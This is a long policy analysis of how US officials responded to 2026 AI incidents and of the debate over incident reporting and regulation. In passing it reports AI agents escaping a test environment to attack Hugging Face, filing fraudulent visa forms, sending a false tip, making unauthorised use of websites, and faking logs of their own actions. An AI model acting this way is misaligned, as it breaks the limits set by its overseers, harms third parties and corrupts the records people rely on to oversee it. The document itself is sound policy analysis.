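|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 8 days | 1 day | 9 days | FTC and state investigations; California's lawsuit |
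| Three organisations | About 2 to 4 months for the earliest | Unclear | Unclear | FTC investigation |
| Government sites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No penalty announced |
| Visa forms, August | About 3 to 9 weeks | About 1 to 2 weeks | 38 to 68 days | Federal demand to repair the harm; no penalty announced |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days | Federal demand to repair the harm; no penalty announced |

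The visa form from May took longest, between 130 and 160 days. According to OpenAI's own dates, the company took nine days to tell Hugging Face about the July attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives ten, based on a Wall Street Journal report.

No known law required the developers to make any of these disclosures. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold. State data-breach laws cover personal information and mostly require the organisation that held it to notify. A 2022 federal law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but that duty also falls on the victim. A victim can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and although Hugging Face did notice the attack, it couldn't tell the FBI who the AI agents belonged to.

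Most of the known delay came before the developer discovered the problem. In the Philadelphia case, a 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have cut the total delay from 81 days to 75. If OpenAI's dates are right, the deadline would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company within about a day of discovering the problem. A duty to monitor agents properly would have helped more than a deadline.

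A duty to report near misses might have helped as well. If OpenAI had had to report unauthorised internet access within 72 hours of seeing it, officials could have had a report by the end of May, about six weeks before the attack. They might not have known what to do with it, but a thorough report might have given Hugging Face a reason to check its defences, because agents had already used exposed credentials belonging to its users in May. OpenAI believes that work was unrelated to the July attack.

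The agencies were still setting up the June order's review of new models, so its supporters can fairly say that July was too early to judge it. The review might not have caught the problem, because the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Another hacking test would have added little, since OpenAI was running one when its agents escaped. The weak point was OpenAI's containment, which the order doesn't direct officials to inspect.

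### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after the White House Accord. Its leaders are Clayton, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group is to review how agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures, and to recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers.

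Anthropic's disclosures gave the group its first case within a week. On 9 October the group's leaders announced that companies must report incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. They called this a critical national security duty and "not optional", according to RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Clayton also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and everyone affected.

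UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the group named no way to monitor compliance and no penalty, although the headline suggests a legal requirement. A company that ignored the demand would not be breaking a reporting law, but it would risk the administration's anger, which had already proved expensive for Anthropic. The group also described the visa forms and the false tip as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. "Fraudulent" is a strong word, since nobody at Anthropic is known to have intended either act, and prosecutors would probably have as much trouble proving intent here as in the hacking cases.

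The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and set up three committees, CNA reported:

- Reporting and response, under Michael, which is to design the system for laboratories to warn the government.
- Critical infrastructure, under Kupor.
- Law enforcement and responsibility, under Ferguson.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also lead a working group on carrying out the Accord. The Labor Department will receive reports on AI's effects on jobs. The day after the meeting, Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, so the government would rely on existing laws. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while he helps to design the system through which they are supposed to confide in the government. Either company's lawyers might hesitate to send a frank early warning to a group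 that includes him.

Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October, saying of AI products that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He cited the visa forms as a reason to consider making incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk. He also wanted candid exchanges between government and industry that wouldn't hold developers back.

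Compulsory reporting would be a notable change for the administration, whose March framework for Congress proposed no accident reports. It would need legal authority from either a new statute or the Defense Production Act. Clayton's statement about responsibility doesn't change the law, but it could influence which cases federal agencies pursue. He may have meant that a developer must repair the damage, which Anthropic would be unlikely to dispute, or that it should be liable in court, which depends on statutes and judges.

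The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to work with Clayton's group. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. That work is useful, but none of these was responsible for the incidents of 2026.

As of early December, Clayton's group does not appear to have published a reporting protocol or any recommendations. Its most concrete public step has been agreeing a timetable with the Accord's signatories on 3 December. Its recommendations are due after 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027 counting from Trump's announcement, or 12 February counting from the adoption of the charter, as Stan (2026) does in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

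### Did the companies or the government contain the problem?

The companies handled most of the response themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' intrusions, paused some of their work and repaired their systems without being ordered to. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. It also published embarrassing findings, including that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings in ways the company hadn't intended. Anthropic searched for accidents that some of its victims hadn't noticed. It also told the police about a tip that their spam filter had already caught.

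A strict law might have discouraged some of this, because a company that expects a fine for every accident has a reason not to search old records carefully, unless the law also penalises it for failing to look. Officials who prefer voluntary cooperation can argue that Anthropic searched more widely than any reporting rule would have required.

Other officials were frustrated that they had to ask OpenAI for so much information. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the company for its logs. Casar (2026) called its reply "insufficient" because it didn't include them. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models. OpenAI responded to senators' inquiries by pointing to its investigation and published report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question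 OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley opened a Senate investigation the same week and asked for documents by 1 October.

The outside assessment was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined the agents' activity between 7 and 13 July. Hawley complained that they couldn't question the prototype, which was involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted the assessment. The assessment did not establish when OpenAI learned that its agents were misbehaving, so the public still depends on the company for that date. Hawley believes that OpenAI knew and let the tests continue. The decision of 27 June partly supports him, although OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other in early July.

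Governments can still demand information by subpoena. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) released a letter from several states accusing OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month, about seven weeks before the FTC did. But a subpoena helps officials reconstruct an accident only after they have learned of it.

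The companies have a good record after discovering an accident, but it covers only the accidents that became public. On 9 September Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages earlier in the year. Outside investigators had found the activity, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The activity fell short of hacking, and OpenAI may have thought it too minor to mention, but it made that judgement alone.

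The eight days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery were tolerable because the agents were looking for help with a test. An agent damaging a hospital network or copying itself to other servers could have done far more harm in that time, and the government would have had no independent way to find out that an American developer was the source.

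## Why do some officials say no new regulation is needed?

Officials who oppose new rules for AI developers don't deny the break-ins of 2026, but they think the government can already punish the companies responsible and that those companies have strong reasons of their own to prevent a repeat. They also expect new rules to help China or the largest developers more than the public. But few of them want Congress to do nothing. President Trump and David Sacks want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and in September two senior Senate Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk.

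### Who opposes what

Trump's position is the firmest. His remarks on 14 September suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI (Business Standard, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Two weeks later, outside the White House, Johnson promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate" (Bennett and Mollenkamp, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

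Sacks opposes new regulation a little less firmly. In June he said he was "open to evidence" of a problem and wanted "one rulebook" in place of differing state laws, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also opposes new regulation, though one of his clearest public statements was about international rules. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI.

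Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, would go further than Trump. Thune told reporters on 14 September that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". The draft he and Cruz were discussing with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. It might also let the government block a release, subject to a court challenge, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement, Everett (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

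| Position | Officials | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| No new duties on developers for now | Trump, Johnson, Sacks | Existing law and voluntary pledges; Trump and Sacks also want to displace state laws |
| Rules that the industry helps to write | Senator Thom Tillis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Tillis would turn some of the industry's own rules into law; Bessent has worked on plans for an independent regulator |
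| A federal law limited to the gravest risks | Cruz, Thune | A duty to guard against catastrophe; Cruz wants judges involved and state laws displaced |
| Compulsory incident reports | Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force | Says the government should consider them |

Bessent's regulator would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The Straits Times reported in September that the plan was still at the drafting stage.

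Displacing state laws would reduce regulation unless Congress replaced them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, made this objection in June to an early draft of the FRONTIER Act. It said the draft relied mostly on the federal government for oversight even though Congress had repeatedly failed to protect the public from AI, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*.

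### Existing power

Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, but his only example was his administration's treatment of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, offers better support for Trump's side. On 16 September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked his company, Delangue said the legal system for cyberattacks "is already working well today". He thought officials mainly needed to enforce it and adapt it to AI, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026).

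Delangue is a victim who doesn't want a new law, and his view deserves consideration. However, he was answering a question about penalties for cyberattacks, and his answer didn't cover biological weapons or how to prevent such attacks. He also doesn't plan to sue OpenAI, so his case won't show whether the existing law works. His company hosts open-source models, whose developers could suffer badly under a licensing system.

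The Justice Department is trying to make fuller use of existing laws. A memorandum of 13 October directed the department's new task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to write guidance on prosecuting them, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The guidance could show developers what prosecutors regard as reckless, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent where a statute requires it.

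Trump's claim is strong when people deliberately use AI to commit crimes. It is much weaker when an AI agent attacks without being told to, or when officials want to stop a dangerous model before it does harm. It is also an awkward argument against legislation, because if the government can already take a model offline, a statute defining when it may do so would give companies some protection from arbitrary orders.

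### The race with China

Sacks told Fox Business on 8 June that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, could make the United States lose the race because it was "only six to nine months ahead of China". In September, Trump put the lead at about a year. Johnson argues that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China, with serious consequences for national security, according to WQCS's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

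How much a rule would shorten the lead Sacks describes depends on what it delays. A 90-day review, as in the May draft of the June order, would use up a third to a half of that lead if the developer could do nothing else in the meantime. But a developer can train its next model while officials test the last one, so each release would come 90 days later and the delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next. By the same reasoning, a 30-day review would shorten the lead by about a month. A ban on training would shorten it far more, because the lead would keep shrinking for as long as the ban lasted.

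Some rules would not delay releases and might protect the US lead. A rival that steals a model's weights gains months of work at once. When Wang and colleagues graded companies on their voluntary commitments, the companies scored worst on protecting their weights. Requiring accident reports wouldn't delay a release either. The administration has accepted some delay for security, since its export order took two of the country's best models offline for 18 days.

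China's own rules are a partial test of the argument. Since August 2023, China has required developers of chatbots and similar services that could sway public opinion to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Straits Times reports that companies such as Moonshot AI are nonetheless challenging the American lead, so a check before release doesn't by itself prevent a country from catching up. But China's review is largely about politically unacceptable content and doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so the comparison provides little evidence about the burden of testing for catastrophic risks.

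Sacks also doubts that China would join a global agreement. AI safety was a leading subject of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Washington in September, and afterwards the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither measure limits what either country may build, so Sacks's doubt is still reasonable. But he can't assume that China's leaders oppose all restraint. Gold (2026) found in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi.

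American rules also can't recall a Chinese model that anyone can download. That is a good reason to prepare defences that work whoever built the model, such as DNA screening and faster software repairs, but not to ignore American developers, whose models caused all the break-ins described so far. The China argument is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone, which most of the bills before Congress don't propose.

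### Rules as a moat

The most direct accusation against the companies came from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said at Georgetown University on 15 September that they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Baker Botts summarises this as a warning against an anti-competitive "moat". He was particularly suspicious because Amodei had asked for regulation and an antitrust waiver at the same time. Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

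The administration has had this worry since at least February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that officials should ask whether safety rules requested by a big company would benefit the public or the company. Outside the administration, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. By then, OpenAI had been lobbying for months for federal rules that included compulsory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

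Fixed compliance costs could protect large developers from smaller competitors. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, whereas Anthropic, with 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, would have spent about 0.2%. Waiting for a licence could hurt the smaller company even more if it had only one product to sell.

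Ferguson and Sacks describe the industry differently. In August Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Sacks says OpenAI and Anthropic have a "duopoly". If Ferguson is right, the leading companies have a motive to keep newcomers out. But a law limited to the frontier would hardly affect newcomers if Sacks is right, because they haven't reached it yet.

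Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties, as California did. They can also refuse the antitrust waiver, which several antitrust experts consider unnecessary. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, says his company doesn't need one to discuss safety with its rivals.

The voluntary system also protects established developers from competition, since the largest developers previewed the secret testing framework and the Accord's six signatories will set standards together. Ferguson's warning is a good reason to read the companies' proposals sceptically and to write the rules in public, but keeping the present arrangements wouldn't solve the problem he describes.

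### Approval and censorship

Sacks added a political argument on a podcast released on 7 November, after the midterm elections. He predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department whose staff could refuse to approve a model until its developer dealt with their concerns. He expected those concerns to include "disinformation" and dissenting opinions, and foresaw a "surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). His evidence was the pressure officials put on social media companies during the Covid pandemic. In 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over that pressure because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not rule on whether the government had broken the law.

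Some Democrats want a powerful agency. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, campaigned for one that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. His plan is about safety, but an official could use those powers to delay a model for other reasons while citing safety.

Political pressure on developers already exists under the present system, which weakens this argument for keeping it. Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, and it did so without an AI department created by Congress. A law could restrict officials to acting on named catastrophic risks, require them to publish their reasons and let a court overrule them quickly. Cruz proposed a similar safeguard on 29 September, when he said he preferred "independent judges" while blocking a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have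 given enforceable standards to a new board in the Commerce Department.

Sacks's warning is a strong reason not to create a general power to approve models, but it hardly applies to a duty to report that an AI agent has broken into someone's computers.

### Too early to write standards

In the same speech, Cruz said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". The concern is that a law could require developers to keep using today's methods long after better ones exist.

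Recent history supports him. The White House commitments of 2023 fairly summarized good practice at the time, but they barely mentioned AI agents escaping from tests. If Congress had turned them into detailed legal requirements, developers might have spent the next three years perfecting the wrong checks. Evaluators still have no standard process for testing how safely agents behave, so a statute that prescribed one now would probably need replacing soon.

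Congress can avoid much of this by letting companies choose their methods. A duty to keep logs, report escapes and maintain a working shutdown doesn't depend on how a model is trained. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft similarly requires "reasonable" precautions, though Reuters couldn't find out what would count as reasonable. A vague duty can still apply when the technology changes, but companies may not know what it requires until a court decides.

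Waiting also takes longer than it seems, because agencies need time to write regulations after a law passes. If Congress passed a law on 1 June 2027 and gave an agency 180 days to write them, as the FRONTIER Act would, the regulations would be due on 28 November. Congress has put off acting on AI before. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, with little result, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner told the Associated Press, which wrote the article. If Congress passed a law in the weeks after a catastrophe, it would be the kind of hasty legislation Cruz wants to avoid.

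So the timing argument counts against writing detailed tests into a statute, but not against collecting evidence, which regulators will need to write better standards later.

### The companies' own incentives

Sacks's fullest statement of the case against regulation is a long post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. Amodei had just called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. "You guys are the frontier," Sacks replied, telling them to slow down if they thought it necessary and to stop pretending they needed permission. He said they already had reason to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if a model enables a damaging cyberattack.

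The point about customers is persuasive for everyday faults. A bank won't keep paying for an agent that strays into other companies' systems, and it will probably notice if the agent does. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this. Customers put much less pressure on a company over rare disasters, because a model that helps a terrorist can still work well for its paying customers.

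Liability has a similar weakness, since a bankrupt company can't pay for the worst accidents. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, thinks the stock market also weakens the incentive to be safe. On 29 September he asked whether anyone trusted "companies that are rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to put safety above the value of their shares. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

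Sacks's advice to slow down would also be difficult to carry out. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it". Agreements between dominant rivals to hold back a product are a standard subject of antitrust law, and in the same post he accused the companies of wanting to form a "cartel". He may believe that the law already allows agreements about safety. Even so, the companies would have to trust each other, and neither could bind Google, Meta or xAI.

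In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees with Sacks that developers should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this makes regulation unnecessary. He cites a reply to Sacks from the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out that somebody still has to pass new liability laws or work out how the current ones apply to AI.

The European Union has gone further in that direction than the United States. Its strict product-liability rules start on 9 December, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The rules treat software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Sacks's theory would have firmer legal support under such rules. But the EU hasn't substituted liability for regulation, since its AI Act also imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable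 models.

### Doubts about the forecasts

In June, Sacks called AI "the new climate change", an alleged imminent catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it". In September, he told an interviewer that the fear was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Johnson also thinks the warnings of human extinction are overstated, and Trump has called the issue a "hoax".

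The doubters are right that nobody can measure the probability of extinction. Forecasts of it rest on judgements about systems that don't exist yet, and informed people disagree widely. Researchers have direct evidence on some nearer dangers, and part of it is reassuring. In the randomized trial, for example, AI models from mid-2025 didn't help novices complete laboratory work.

But the evidence has changed since Sacks spoke in June, when he already accepted that Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon". Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The attack shows that a leading developer can lose track of its agents for days, which many people would have called speculation a year earlier. It was not a catastrophe and doesn't prove that one is coming.

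Sacks also suspects the companies' motives. He said that unless Amodei and Altman slowed down on their own, their warnings would look like a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". The companies can gain from such warnings, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. But the warnings also had a financial cost, as AI-related shares fell worldwide on the Monday after industry leaders called for a slower pace. The charge is also harder to make against Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September partly because his colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

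Some of the warnings are specific enough to check. Amodei said in September that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months, as early as March 2027. If they can't do so by then, officials should trust his next forecast less. But officials can only find out by testing the models, and developers currently choose whether to allow that. Someone who thinks the evidence is weak has good reason to oppose drastic measures, but also to want compulsory testing and accident reports.

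### How the administration's position moved

In 2025 the administration's main aim was to remove rules. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and three weeks later Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. In November Trump said the country must have "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state systems. House Republicans considered adding a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill but gave up, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive*. Republican senators Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson had opposed an earlier version. In December Trump signed his own order against state AI laws.

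Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 split the administration. The Straits Times reports that some officials, including Vance, raised the idea of using the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose information. Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March, called Trump to stop a draft of the June order because he thought it was too restrictive. The order Trump signed was voluntary, but within two weeks the Commerce Department was using compulsory export controls against Anthropic.

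In September Trump went back to dismissing the demands for new rules as part of a conspiracy, and then obtained the Accord. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

The administration became more demanding in October, when Clayton's group insisted on incident reports and Clayton raised the idea of requiring them by law. The Justice Department kept to the earlier position in its memorandum that month, asking for advice on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

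In late November Trump did announce one compulsory rule, saying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026). Over two years the administration had moved from removing safety rules to pressing companies for voluntary reviews, audits and reports. As of early December, it does not appear to have asked Congress to require any of these by law.

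## Why do other officials want binding rules?

Officials who want binding rules doubt that a company can stay careful while its rivals move faster. They also object that the government learns of dangers late, and mostly from the companies that create them. Some add that a few executives are deciding how much danger everyone else faces. Most would require developers to report accidents and submit to independent tests, but they disagree about licences, shutdown powers and bans.

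### Why one company won't slow down alone

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that OpenAI and Anthropic care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. Officials usually only hint at this argument. Senator Brian Schatz, for example, doubted that companies heading for record share sales would put safety first. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest in acting on it, announcing a bill in the second week of September that would pause advanced AI development at every company until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

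An example shows why a promise might not be enough. Suppose companies A and B can each slow down for safety work or race ahead. The table gives invented figures for each company's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, after the cost of any accidents.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| A races | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

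If company B slows down, company A earns 10 by racing and 8 by slowing. If B races, A earns 5 by racing and 2 by slowing. A earns more by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both companies race and earn 5 each when they could have earned 8 each by slowing down. Promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because each would earn more by breaking the promise.

A law can change the result if the penalties for racing exceed the profit a company gains from it. That profit is at most $3 billion here, so a fine of just over $3 billion would be enough if regulators caught every violation. If they caught only half, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, so a law meant to restrain a race would need much larger penalties or a power to order a company to stop.

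The argument fails if customers abandon a reckless company, so that racing against a slow rival earns 7 instead of 10. A company that expects its rival to slow down then does better by slowing down too, but one that expects its rival to race should still race. These companies need proof that the other has slowed down more than they need a huge fine, and outside audits could supply that proof. David Sacks's advice that the companies should simply slow down depends on a stronger assumption, that a careful company earns more even when its rival races.

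Companies may also keep their promises if they face the same choice every year. In the original table, a company that breaks a promise gains $2 billion at first but loses $3 billion in every later year if its rival starts racing too. Those later losses are less likely to deter a company from breaking its promise if it thinks an early lead could decide the contest. OpenAI raises this possibility when it says AI could speed up AI development. A rule for A and B also does little good if company C is in China and keeps racing, which is why opponents of regulation bring up China so often.

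The events of 2026 roughly fit the original table, since companies paused for a few weeks but Anthropic dropped its promise of an open-ended halt. The argument therefore supports a common rule for long or expensive precautions more strongly than it supports legislation for repairs that a sensible company would make anyway.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Ten House members from both parties, led by Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, wrote to House leaders on 15 September. They asked Congress to respond to the summer's "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. "The Congress may not receive another warning shot," they added. They cited the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

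Congress tends to wait for a crisis. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points out that its last run of large bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, followed the Covid pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Waiting is tolerable when the first crisis leaves the country able to learn from it. But a released pathogen would keep spreading while Congress debated, and courts couldn't compensate the people it killed.

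Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a webinar on 10 November that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for a risk to humanity's survival. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Persily suggested incident reports and testing before release as further safeguards.

The best reply is that excessive caution can also do permanent harm. If a safety review delays a medical discovery by a year, some patients will die in that year. If China overtakes the United States, a later Congress may be unable to restore the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson had such harms in mind when he said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

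Still, Congress can shorten a review that proves too slow, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. This is a reason for brief checks before the most dangerous steps, but only for models that could plausibly do irreversible harm. Officials need some way to identify those models.

Irreversibility is also a weaker argument for accident reports than their supporters sometimes assume. A report helps prevent a catastrophe if smaller accidents come first and somebody acts on them. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, only a test, a secure environment or a working shutdown could have helped. For this reason, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has promoted a "kill switch" bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Mollenkamp and Behrmann report that the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

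### What the government doesn't know

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their bill to test advanced models. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender quotes. The ten House members also complained of "self-selected public reporting", meaning companies choose which accidents the public hears about.

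The break-ins support their complaint. OpenAI missed its own agents' attack for days, and in November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still waiting for answers to his detailed questions. A company's records may also be misleading. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the House members cited the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, which found that agents had successfully faked records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The reviewers considered the faking small-scale, but a regulator who received only the company's summary might never learn of it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasons for acting are getting harder to understand.

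Opponents can fairly object that a legal duty might make the companies less open than they have been. A law could reduce that risk by punishing companies more heavily for hiding an accident than for having one.

Hawley also said on 15 September that the administration was already doing some testing informally, which he welcomed, and that he wanted to "firm it up" so that it would continue. This argument for putting the tests in a statute applies even if every company is cooperating today.

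### Who should judge whether a model is safe?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in December that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. She said the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why he "cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to legislate, according to an Associated Press article published by WPXI. But the hearing that prompted her remark was about Nvidia and the danger of advanced chips reaching China, and it provided no evidence on how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models.

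On 15 September, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told colleagues to "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants" and called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Her position doesn't depend on executives' character, because even a well-meaning developer that has spent billions on a model has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. Its staff may also miss a problem because of the same blind spots that caused it.

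The next day, a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund set out its minimum terms for a federal law in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Under these terms, the government would set enforceable standards, independent evaluators would carry out mandatory audits, and states could add stricter rules.

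A sceptic can reply that the government isn't a neutral judge either. A federal court found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views. The government's testing centre also has a tiny budget, and its experts may understand a new model less well than the people who built it. These objections apply more to political appointees deciding which models may be sold than to independent testing, since an accredited auditor would be independent of the developer without answering to the White House.

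Representative Lori Trahan has tried to answer part of this objection. She says the FRONTIER Act would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the security agencies. Published findings would let outsiders check the government's judgement as well as the company's.

### Public consent and the opinion polls

Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Unlike a player of that game, most people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe have had no say in whether to take the risk. Sanders said in September that it was "irresponsible for society to allow" the companies to keep making their products more advanced, and in December he called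 AI development a national emergency.

Polls show widespread worry about AI. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

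The worry predated the warnings that industry leaders gave in September. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll published in May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026). A YouGov (2026) poll that month found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, a higher share than AP-NORC found in September.

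Republicans' views are less clear. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 66% of them said AI was advancing too quickly, while AP-NORC found that only about half did in September. Trump's attacks on the warnings may have changed some minds, but the gap could also come from differences in the polls' questions and samples.

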